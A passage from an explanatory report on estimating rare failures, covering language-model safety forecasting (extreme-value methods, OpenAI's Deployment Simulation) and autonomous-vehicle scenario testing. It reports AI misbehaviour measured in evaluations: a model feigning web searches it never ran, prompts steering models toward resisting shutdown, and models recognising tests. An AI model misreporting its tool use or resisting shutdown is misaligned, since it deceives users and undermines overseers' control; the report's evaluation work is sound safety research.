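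Most of the failures in the table are not very rare. Even for Sonnet, 3,700 direct runs would have produced about one runaway answer on average. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four settings, running RareTrap five times in each. In every setting, RareTrap's average estimate was within direct sampling's margin of error. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover, and the method's performance on one-in-a-million failures remains untested.

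The method handles tied scores poorly. If 20 of 100 samples share the score that sets the threshold and all are kept, more than the worst tenth remains, but the calculation still multiplies by 0.1. RareTrap does not correct for this. In one setting with Qwen3-14B, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two levels in a row, and the paper gives no probability for that setting.

Subset simulation is of limited use for many severe failures because it needs a score that shows how close each output is to failure. When a judge scores outputs from 1 to 10, ties are common. Some failures also have no milder version. For example, an assistant that reveals an account balance only when a particular condition holds may give ordinary answers to every other input. Those answers would all get the same score, so the simulation would have no way to select inputs closer to the failure.

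### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

Even accurate failure probabilities for a thousand inputs leave open how bad the worst of a million will be. Angell and colleagues answer part of this question with a simple formula. Let F(t) be the share of tested inputs whose failure probability is at most t. If n new inputs come from the same distribution, the chance that at least one exceeds t is

1 − F(t)ⁿ.

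If 1% of tested inputs exceed t, for instance, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new inputs will. The formula worked well when 30% of the 7,725 rewritten requests were used to predict the rest. This was a fairly easy check, though, because the random split put different wordings of the same request in both groups. The formula also can't predict anything worse than the worst result in testing, because if no tested input exceeds t, F(t) is 1 and the predicted chance is zero.

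Jones and colleagues, at Anthropic, extrapolate beyond the worst tested input. They use extreme-value theory, which describes the largest of many random values in much the same way as the bell curve describes averages. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three known shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the one called the Gumbel distribution, and they apply it to a score based on each input's failure probability:

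score = −log(−log f).

The score rises with f and can take any value, so a forecast can never produce a probability above 1.

For a Gumbel distribution, the chance that a score exceeds s is 1 − exp(−e^(−(s − μ)/β)), where μ sets the location of the distribution and β its spread. When s is large, this is very nearly e^(−(s − μ)/β), and the logarithm of that is a straight line in s. If Q is the score that only one input in n exceeds, then

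log(1/n) = aQ + b,

which gives

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The tester fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then uses the formula with a larger n. (The formula for Q printed in the paper has the wrong sign in front of b.)

Suppose that in tests the top 1% of inputs each fail with probability at least 10⁻⁴, and the top 0.1% with probability at least 10⁻³. Using natural logarithms, the two scores are −2.22 and −1.93, so a is about −8.0 and b about −22.4. For n = 100,000, Q is −1.36, which gives a failure probability of about 2%. With the sign as printed, the formula would give 99%.

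This calculation also has a shortcut. In the example, −log f falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, when n grows tenfold. Each further tenfold increase reduces it by a quarter of its current value, to 5.2 and then 3.9, so f reaches e^(−3.9), or about 2%.

Extrapolation magnifies small errors in the measured probabilities. If the top 0.1% of inputs started at 5 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻³, the forecast would fall from 2% to 0.6%. If they started at 2 × 10⁻³, it would rise to 6%. Twofold errors in opposite directions thus give forecasts that differ about tenfold, and the fit depends on only ten inputs.

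### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The team used 100, 500 or 1,000 of them to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, "failure" meant writing one particular sentence, because calculating a model's probability of writing a given sentence takes little compute. This definition excludes harmful answers worded any other way.

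Of the forecasts for the worst request, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave estimates that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a developer. In a related experiment, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so at longer range.

On average, forecast and truth differed by a factor of about 50, so many of the forecasts outside the tenfold range must have been very far off. Many of the probabilities were too small for this to matter much in practice, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Forecasts based on larger tests were more accurate. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the results were within a factor of ten.

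A smaller experiment tested failures closer to those that developers worry about. The team sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would fail more than half the time.

The team also tested whether system prompts would lead a model answering multiple-choice questions to choose options such as resisting a shutdown. The average error in the predicted probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when no tested prompt had yet made the model favour the bad option, which is when a forecast is most useful.

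The worst input is not the only source of risk. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the failure probabilities of n inputs, the chance of at least one failure when each runs once is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ).

If 100,000 inputs each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, even though no single input looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast this probability, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average when they started from 1,000 requests.

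All of these forecasts assume that the tests and actual use share the same distribution. Jones and colleagues drew the requests for both from the same generator, so they did not test what happens when users behave differently. They suggest drawing the tests from past traffic or a small trial release, but attackers may adapt to a new model, and ordinary users may find new uses for it.

The assumption of a smooth tail is just as important. If one input in a million triggers a fault unrelated to the system's ordinary weaknesses, the ten riskiest of 1,000 inputs will almost certainly not reveal it. The forecast could fit the test data perfectly and still miss the most harmful failure. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but forecasting from 1,000 tests to a billion uses requires extrapolating by a factor of a million.

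### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, from June 2026, tests a new model on real conversations instead of artificial inputs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and everything after it, and had the new model write that reply. Judges then counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. After the model's release, the team ran the same judges on its real conversations to check the forecasts.

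The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of four models. About 700,000 of them came from the deployment of GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, and were used mainly to check the predictions rather than replayed to make them. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 used conversations with GPT-5.2. The team revised these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before anyone looked at the results.

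OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies would typically lead to a forecast of about 15 or 7. The average error was a factor of 1.75. "Tail errors" can be roughly tenfold, but OpenAI uses that term for the largest errors, not the errors for the rarest behaviours.

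The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a fairly common behaviour, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the results with its original behaviour. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay system and the real service, such as tools that behaved differently. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

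The simulation did not clearly beat simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Its forecast was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours and worse for nine, and the team's planned statistical test found no overall advantage. This is partly because many rates hardly changed. Among the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer for eight. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model differs from the old one, which is also when developers most need a forecast.

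Models rarely recognise replays as tests, which is another advantage for safety testing. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replays and 5.4% of the real conversations as tests. For conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

### Why replays miss the rarest failures

Deployment Simulation samples directly from use, so it has the same limit as any direct sample. OpenAI states that it cannot measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of being missed in 200,000 replays. Estimates are also imprecise for behaviours somewhat more common than this. The simulation predicted extremist content in 1.3 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4, or only two or three cases in 200,000 conversations, while the real rate was 4.6 per 100,000. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, there is a 90% chance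 that it won't appear in a million replays. By the rule of three, finding no failures in those replays would give a 95% upper bound of 30 in 10 million.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This is importance sampling applied to inputs, which engineers also use to speed up driving tests. Suppose one conversation in 100 is about medication, and severe failures occur only in these, at a rate of one in 10,000. The overall rate is one in a million, so 200,000 ordinary replays would contain 0.2 failures on average. If half of the replays were about medication, the 200,000 would contain about ten failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 10 × 0.02/200,000, or one in a million.

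Reweighting helps only if the developer knows which conversations are risky. If the failures actually occur in conversations about insurance, the new sample is more likely to miss them because it contains only about half as many of those conversations as before. Reweighting also cannot help if the failure requires a new feature that appears in none of the old conversations.

The replays also cover only part of how people use these models. The main study excluded business accounts, programming agents, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software. It replayed one reply at a time, whereas an agent can do harm through a long series of actions. A separate test used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff worked with programming agents. A language model simulated the agents' tools so that an unreleased model could not damage real systems. When the simulator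 had access to the original session, the code and records of earlier tool results, a judge comparing simulated and real sessions picked the real one only about half the time.

Outside researchers usually can't obtain private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Public data can therefore give a rough idea of common failures, but a sample of that size is even less likely to include rare ones.

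The methods can also be combined. Importance sampling could give Jones and colleagues' forecast the probability of any harmful answer rather than that of one fixed sentence, and real conversations could provide inputs that match actual use. But combining them would not remove the judge's errors, and the forecast would still depend on the tail following the same trend beyond the observed data.

| Method | What it needs | What it estimates | When it misleads |
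|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Access to the model's internals and a failure-prone version that can produce the same failures | The failure probability of one input | The failure-prone version hardly ever produces an important kind of failure, or the judge's false alarms outnumber real failures |
| Subset simulation (Eshra and colleagues) | A finely graded severity score and inputs that can change in small steps | The share of a defined set of inputs that leads to failure | The inputs differ from real use, many scores tie, or the failure has no milder form |
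| Extreme-value forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Failure probabilities for hundreds of inputs drawn from the same distribution as use | The highest failure probability among many more inputs, and the chance of at least one failure | Use changes, or the worst failures have a cause that the test inputs do not reveal |
| Deployment Simulation (Williams and colleagues) | Recent real conversations and a realistic copy of the service | How often each known kind of failure will occur in use | The failure is too rare for the sample, the copy behaves differently, or a new model changes what users do |

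## Generating driving scenarios to test autonomous vehicles in simulation

Developers can test an autonomous vehicle by much the same process as a language model, with traffic situations in place of prompts.

| Part of the process | Billing assistant | Autonomous vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A logged dispute over a late fee | A logged drive or a crash report |
| Widening | New kinds of dispute | Other roads, weather and traffic |
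| Rewriting | Extra conditions or turns | The same situation, but a car brakes harder or a pedestrian steps out sooner |
| Judge | Reads the transcript and grades the harm | Measures collisions, time to collision and impact speed |

Time to collision is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. It measures how close a run came to a crash, while impact speed roughly measures severity. A simulator tracks the position of every object, so a program can detect a collision without the misreadings of a language-model judge. Deciding whether the vehicle should have avoided the collision is harder. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario together with criteria for passing or failing it.

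### From a description to a single run

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed describing driving scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, so that safety experts can discuss it. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario has a single value from each range, because a simulator needs exact numbers to run it.

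For a cut-in, the functional scenario might read: "The autonomous vehicle is in the left lane of a two-lane motorway. A slower car in the right lane pulls out in front of it to pass a truck." The table shows the other two levels.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the autonomous vehicle | 20 to 36 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the other car | 15 to 30 m/s, and slower than the autonomous vehicle | 20 m/s |
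| Gap when the other car enters the lane | 5 to 60 m | 12 m |
| Road surface | Dry or wet | Dry |

In the concrete scenario, the gap closes at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 1.2 seconds. If the vehicle takes half a second to react and then slows by 6 m/s every second while the other car keeps its speed, they will collide at a relative speed of 4 m/s, or about 14 km/h. If the gap were 15 metres instead of 12, the same reaction would avoid the crash with less than two metres to spare.

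Menzel and colleagues also let developers attach a probability distribution to each range and record how parameters depend on one another. These distributions serve as the usage distribution, so the share of runs that crash estimates the crash rate for this kind of cut-in only if the tester samples from them.

The three levels are still in use. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car manufacturer that derived logical scenarios for a lane-keeping system from a UN regulation. But running every combination of parameter values soon becomes impossible. Ten parameters with ten values each give 10 billion concrete scenarios, and other drivers in real traffic also keep changing what they do. Testers therefore use search methods to find the combinations that lead to crashes.

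### Searching for the likeliest crash

Adaptive stress testing trains an agent, by reinforcement learning, to find likely sequences of disturbances that cause the vehicle to fail. At each step of a simulation, the agent chooses disturbances that would otherwise be random, such as the movements of pedestrians, the wind or errors in the vehicle's sensors.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. The learner's reward has three parts:

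- R, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failing
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is the likelihood of disturbance x in situation s.

Before any run has failed, the miss distance helps the learner by showing which runs came closest to failing. The third part makes the learner look for likely failures. Adding the logarithms of several likelihoods gives the logarithm of their product, and that product is the likelihood of the whole path.

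The reward should include likelihood because a learner can almost always cause a crash if anything is allowed. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the vehicle's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that crash, so it reveals little about the vehicle. Including likelihood also favours chains of slightly unusual events over a single very unlikely one. Suppose one crash takes four steps with a probability of 0.5 each and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, while another takes five steps with a probability of 0.1 each. The paths have probabilities of about 6 and 10 in a million, so the learner earns more reward for the second crash, in which no single step is very unusual.

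The learner doesn't need access to the simulator's internals. It can choose the seeds for the simulator's random-number generator, and engineers can replay a failure by reusing the same seeds. In another version, the learner runs two systems side by side and looks for likely failures that occur in only one of them. Developers can use this to check whether an update has introduced a weakness.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The learner controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. A crash scored 0. A run without a crash lost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian, so finding any crash took priority over finding a likely one. The researchers knew the driving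 program was unsafe, because it ignored anyone not yet in the road. The learner exploited this weakness to cause collisions.

Instead of likelihood, Koren and colleagues' reward used a penalty of log(1 + M) at each step, where M is roughly the number of standard deviations between the disturbance and the expected one. This penalty can favour a less likely path. Under the normal distributions they used for pedestrians and sensors, a disturbance lowers the log-likelihood by M²/2. One disturbance of nine standard deviations would therefore lower it by 40.5, while nine disturbances of one standard deviation would lower it by a total of 4.5. But the penalty is 2.3 for the one extreme disturbance and 6.2 for the nine mild ones, so the learner would choose the far less likely path.

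A "likely" crash is also only as realistic as the traffic model behind it. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians, on average, keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction whatever the car does. In *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024), Hao, Cui and colleagues found that searches aimed only at causing crashes produce odd ones, such as two cars colliding rear to rear. They trained a model to imitate drivers in two sets of real traffic recordings, then rewarded a learner for collisions and close approaches and for driving much as that model would.

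Adaptive stress testing has two further limits for rare severe failures. First, the original reward does not depend on how severe a failure is, so the learner is rewarded more for finding a likely scrape than a less likely fatal crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changed the reward to include both severity and likelihood. Second, the search finds a single path to a crash and does not estimate the crash rate. If the most likely path has a probability of 10 in a million, but 10,000 other paths each have a probability of 1 in a million, the total probability of a crash is about 1%, a thousand times that of the path the search finds.

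### Learning from weaker drivers

A miss distance is useful only if failures have milder forms. Subset simulation has the same limitation because it needs a graded score. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a DeepMind study, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found a way to search when each run simply fails or succeeds. Earlier versions of a program that learns to drive crash more often than the final one, so the team used their records to train a neural network that predicts the chance of a crash from the starting conditions.

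To find a failure in the final version of a program, the new method drew a batch of starting conditions at random, ran the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until a run ended in failure. In the driving experiment, the starting condition was the shape of a race track and a failure was any collision with a wall. Across five driving programs, random testing needed a median of about 1,000 runs to find a failure, and the new method needed about five. The median reduction in runs was 198-fold. The new method found a failure in 1.1 minutes, or about six minutes including the time to train the predictor, compared with 2.7 hours for random testing.

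The predictor can also help estimate the crash rate through importance sampling. Uesato and colleagues sampled each track in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its predicted failure probability, then weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. A track with a predicted risk of 1% is therefore oversampled ten times as much as one with a risk of 0.01%. This method needed 750 runs to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 11,000.

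The efficiency gain for estimation was therefore about 14-fold, much smaller than the gain for finding one failure, because an estimate has to include all the important weaknesses rather than just the first one found.

The method can also help developers choose between versions that rarely fail. In a separate experiment, the team compared 50 versions of a program that keeps a simulated human figure standing. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions. The new method selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select.

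This approach assumes that earlier, weaker versions fail in ways related to the final version's failures. The predictor can be wrong about how often the final version fails, as long as it correctly identifies the most dangerous situations. But if the final version has a failure that earlier versions did not have, tests chosen using the predictor will probably focus on other situations.

### Background cars that turn hostile at critical moments

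Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, a 2023 paper in *Nature*, wanted hostile traffic that would still give the natural crash rate. Their method has five steps:

1. Model natural driving. The team used large records of real driving to build a traffic simulation. Every tenth of a second, it gives each background car a probability for each possible manoeuvre, such as braking, accelerating or changing lanes.
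2. Find critical moments. A program makes a rough, cautious estimate of the chance of a crash within about a second. If there is no meaningful danger, every car drives naturally.
3. Let one car turn hostile. At a critical moment, the program picks the car that poses the greatest danger and a hostile manoeuvre for it, such as cutting in. A neural network sets the probability that the car makes this move. All other cars keep driving naturally.
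4. Train on critical moments alone. The team removes every other moment from the training data and joins the remaining ones together.
5. Weight the crashes. Each crash counts for less if the test made the manoeuvres leading to it more common than they are in real traffic.

The fourth step makes useful information denser, which gives the method its name. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and forced the autonomous vehicle to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes into it. Nothing important happened in the 28 time steps between the two manoeuvres. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to pass the learning signal from the crash back through all of them, and most runs contain no crash. Removing those time steps connects the cut-in directly to the crash.

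In a test of how well an algorithm could learn to cause crashes, removing uncritical moments cut 99.3% of the time steps. The algorithm improved steadily when trained on the remaining data but made no progress when trained on all the data. Feng and colleagues also proved that leaving out these moments does not change the average direction of learning if no manoeuvre by a background car at those moments would have changed the expected result.

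The weight of a run is

weight = product over all steps of (natural probability of the manoeuvre ÷ its probability in the test).

Suppose a cut-in has a natural probability of 1 in 10,000, but the test makes it happen 1 time in 10. A crash that follows a cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 1/1,000. If 10,000 runs, each with one chance for a cut-in, produce 1,000 cut-ins and 50 of those lead to crashes, the raw crash rate is 0.5%. The estimated natural rate is 50 × 0.001/10,000, or 5 in a million. A crash that requires two cut-ins has a weight of one in a million. Each time the car could have cut in but did not, the weight is multiplied by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11.

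The neural network's reward is zero for a run without a crash and negative for a crash, with a larger penalty when the crash's weight is larger. This trains the network to make important crashes common in the test, so that each has a small weight. Rewarding the network for every crash would not make the estimate precise, because a few crashes with large weights could dominate it.

But if the network also controls which runs it learns from, it can reduce its penalties by keeping some crashes out of the training data. When the team gave the network this control, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. They therefore collected the training data using a fixed rule that made the chosen car perform the hostile manoeuvre 1% of the time at critical moments.

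### Results from simulation and test tracks

In the basic simulation, a vehicle drove 400 metres along a two-lane motorway. It crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs with hostile traffic, compared with 1.58 of every 10 million with natural traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the margin of error, as did the rates for different types of crash and the distribution of speed differences at impact. The speed differences matter for estimating severe crashes in particular.

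Reducing the margin of error to 30% of the estimate took 190 million runs in natural traffic and about 91,000 in hostile traffic, a 2,100-fold reduction. The crash rates imply about 30 crashes in the natural runs and 290 in the hostile ones. The same precision required more crashes in hostile traffic because their weights differed, but crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent there. The reduction was 940-fold for 25-kilometre drives and about 2,400-fold at a simulated roundabout.

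The 2023 paper also reports tests of a real car on two tracks in Michigan. Mcity, which runs one of the tracks, explains in *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) that the traffic around the car was virtual. The estimates took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach the precision that would have needed about 25 million and 21 million tests in natural traffic. These reductions of more than 100,000-fold are at the upper end of the 10³ to 10⁵ range that Feng and colleagues report.

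The track results warrant more caution than the simulation results. The full method would still have taken about 10,000 laps, so the team used a simpler model of natural traffic to reduce the number. The car also received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the tests did not show whether its cameras and other sensors would have detected them. The study concentrated on roads and moving vehicles and left conditions such as weather for later work.

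The method speeds up the search only for crashes that other cars' manoeuvres can cause. If a fault made the vehicle steer into a barrier once in 100 million kilometres, whatever the traffic did, hostile traffic would not make this crash more common, so finding it would take as many runs as with natural traffic. The corrected crash rate is also the rate in simulated natural traffic, which may differ from the rate on real roads.

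### Generating whole scenes

In most of these methods, software moves cars and pedestrians around a map. A driving world model generates what the vehicle's sensors would detect, and predicts how the scene would change if the vehicle steered or braked. Developers can therefore use it to test the vehicle's perception as well as its driving.

Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, announced its own world model in February. The company adapted it from Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which builds interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so it can represent things that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo's version produces both camera images and lidar data, which are distance measurements made with laser pulses.

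Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can change the vehicle's own actions, for example to check whether it could safely have kept going instead of yielding. They can change the road, the traffic lights or the behaviour of other road users, which lets them alter a logged drive. And they can use ordinary language to change the weather or time of day, or to generate an entirely new scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant on the road. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have detected.

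This widens testing far beyond logged drives, but Waymo's announcement gives no failure rates. A tester could not calculate one from a set of elephant scenes without knowing how often vehicles meet elephants, and nobody has useful data on that. Such scenes are better suited to finding weaknesses than to estimating risk. As is usual with language-controlled generators, engineers also have to think of a scenario before they can generate it.

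Other models offer similar controls. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes GAIA-2, which was trained on about 25 million video sequences from three countries and offers control over individual road users. *HelloWorld* (2026) generates matching views from seven cameras. *M4World* (2026) lets developers specify what a road user looks like as well as where it is. The paper evaluates the quality of the scenes and how well they follow instructions, but it does not test how a driving system and a generated scene react to each other. That test matters most here, and the paper leaves it for future work.

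A generated driving scene can look realistic and still show the wrong outcome. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out that ordinary driving records contain almost no crashes, and that drivers usually escape the dangerous situations that do occur. A model trained on these records may therefore learn that dangerous situations end well. When the researchers gave two existing models, Vista and GEM, footage from shortly before real collisions, the models often generated a future without the collision.

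In a safety test, this error would lower the measured crash rate, just as a judge that misses failures would, and more simulated driving would not correct it.

The researchers trained a new model on 7,700 clips of routine driving and 7,939 clips from a collection of accident videos, 6,194 of which showed crashes. They gave extra weight in training to the parts of the image that contain other road users, because a car about to cause a crash may occupy only a small area. To check whether the model predicted collisions that did not happen, they tested it on 150 clips without collisions, 50 of them from the accident collection. Without those 50, a model that added a crash to any footage resembling an accident video could have passed. The new model predicted collisions more faithfully, and its false collisions were fairly rare.

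### Scenarios based on the tested system's weaknesses

Language models can also write scenarios as programs for a conventional simulator, as ChatScene does from written descriptions. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scenarios can be diverse and realistic without exposing the weaknesses of the particular system under test. Counting collisions does not identify those weaknesses, because two identical crashes can have different causes. One vehicle may detect a hazard too late, while another detects it in time but hesitates.

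SPHINX, released in June 2026, looks for an explanation of a driving system's failures before it generates new scenarios. It runs the system in a simulator and records which parts of each image influence the controls, how uncertain the system is, and how abruptly its steering, braking and acceleration change. A model that reads both images and text examines the most suspicious moments and describes what went wrong. A language model then writes new scenarios that target that weakness, and the developers retrain the driving system on them.

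In one case, an oncoming car was on the wrong side of the road. The tested system kept accelerating gently, hardly steered, and braked fully only in the last frame examined, which was too late. SPHINX separated this failure into four problems, including failing to slow down before the junction and giving too little attention to the approaching car, and generated training scenarios for each. After retraining, the system released the accelerator and braked early.

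Do and colleagues checked whether the explanations reflected the system's decisions by covering the image regions that SPHINX had identified as important. This clearly changed the steering, while covering random patches made almost no difference. They ran this check on a single sequence of 13 frames.

They then compared SPHINX with ChatScene and LLM-Attacker, which uses several language models to choose and control hostile cars. The table shows the share of difficult scenarios that four driving systems completed without a violation, averaged over five kinds of situation.

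| Driving system | Before retraining | After ChatScene | After LLM-Attacker | After SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22% | 42% | 58% | 86% |
| TransFuser | 31% | 50% | 65% | 88% |
| TCP | 37% | 54% | 70% | 93% |
| RAP-ResNet | 31% | 53% | 68% | 92% |

The improvement is large and consistent, and it fits the earlier example with 100 cells, in which knowing where failures lie helped more than spreading tests out. But the test scenarios came from all three methods, so some resembled SPHINX's training scenarios. Do and colleagues also did not measure diversity or compare targeted and untargeted scenarios from the same generator. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the whole system than for the argument about diversity. They also measure how well retraining worked, not how many severe failures each method found.

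SPHINX rejects scenarios that are physically impossible, that the simulator cannot run, or in which other vehicles break traffic rules. The last check is meant to exclude crashes that no driver could avoid, but it is hard to reconcile with the tests, which include wrong-way drivers. Real drivers break the rules, and a vehicle can often avoid a crash when they do. A strict version of this check would remove some of the situations in which an autonomous vehicle is most likely to crash severely.

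## What simulated driving tests show about crash risk on the road

A crash rate from a simulator is only as accurate for real roads as the simulator's imitation of them. Driving real cars and counting the crashes would check the rate directly, but checking the rate of deaths this way takes an enormous amount of driving.

### How far a fleet would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated that distance. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, with miles in place of tests, showing with 95% confidence that a fleet is no more deadly would take a deathless drive of

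3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance.

Real fleets will have some fatal crashes, and other questions take much longer to answer. The table gives the miles needed to answer three questions, using the rates for human drivers per 100 million miles.

| What the fleet has to establish | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
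|---|---|---|---|
| With no failures at all, that its rate is no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That its rate is lower, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the fleet's death rate were only 5% lower, answering the last question would take 215 billion miles. A much safer fleet would need fewer miles, but at least 275 million, because even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive that far. The human rate also changes (it was 1.73 in 1994), so a fleet that matched human drivers in one decade could have a higher death rate than human drivers in the next. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before release.

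### What Waymo's road record shows

By Waymo's count, its driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, almost the distance in that first calculation. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026, in *Fortune*) reports that the cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers did, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

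The injury figure is based on plenty of data. Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, whoever was at fault, while human drivers would have been in more than 1,000 over the same distance. Waymo weights the human rate by where its cars drive, because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. It also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

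The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison using about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than human drivers', according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower roads probably account for some of the difference in severity.

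Deaths are harder to assess because Waymo's most severe category combines them with serious injuries. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had three crashes in that category, where human drivers would have had 58. A count that small is imprecise, but even nine crashes, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, would be about 85% below the human figure.

At the national rate, human drivers would average about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of causing none over that distance, so a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold. A single death would raise the threshold to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor comparison for Waymo, because it includes motorcycles, rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's own human benchmark leaves out freeways. If deaths fall in proportion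 to serious injuries, Waymo's cars prevent most of them. But a fleet could avoid nearly all ordinary crashes and still have an unusual weakness that kills people, and 271 million miles may be too few to reveal it.

The calculation also assumes a constant death rate. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so older miles may come from a different system. Suppose a new version has driven 10 million miles without a death. Judging from those miles alone, its death rate could still be 30 per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate.

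### How testers score scenario coverage

Road miles accumulate too slowly to judge each new version, so developers also measure how many kinds of situations their tests include. They start from the operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions a driving system is designed for.

A car can leave its intended domain by mistake. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a routing error that sent a Waymo car not cleared for freeways onto US Route 101, where it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV pulled out to pass it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Tests restricted to the car's intended domain would not include this situation.

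Within the domain, five types of road, four kinds of weather, three light levels and six kinds of road user make 360 combinations. Testers often count pairs of conditions instead, such as rain with a cyclist. A suite of 30 well-chosen scenarios can include all 119 pairs and so score 100% on pairwise coverage, but it leaves out 330 of the 360 full combinations. If a failure requires a cyclist, rain and darkness together, the suite may miss it.

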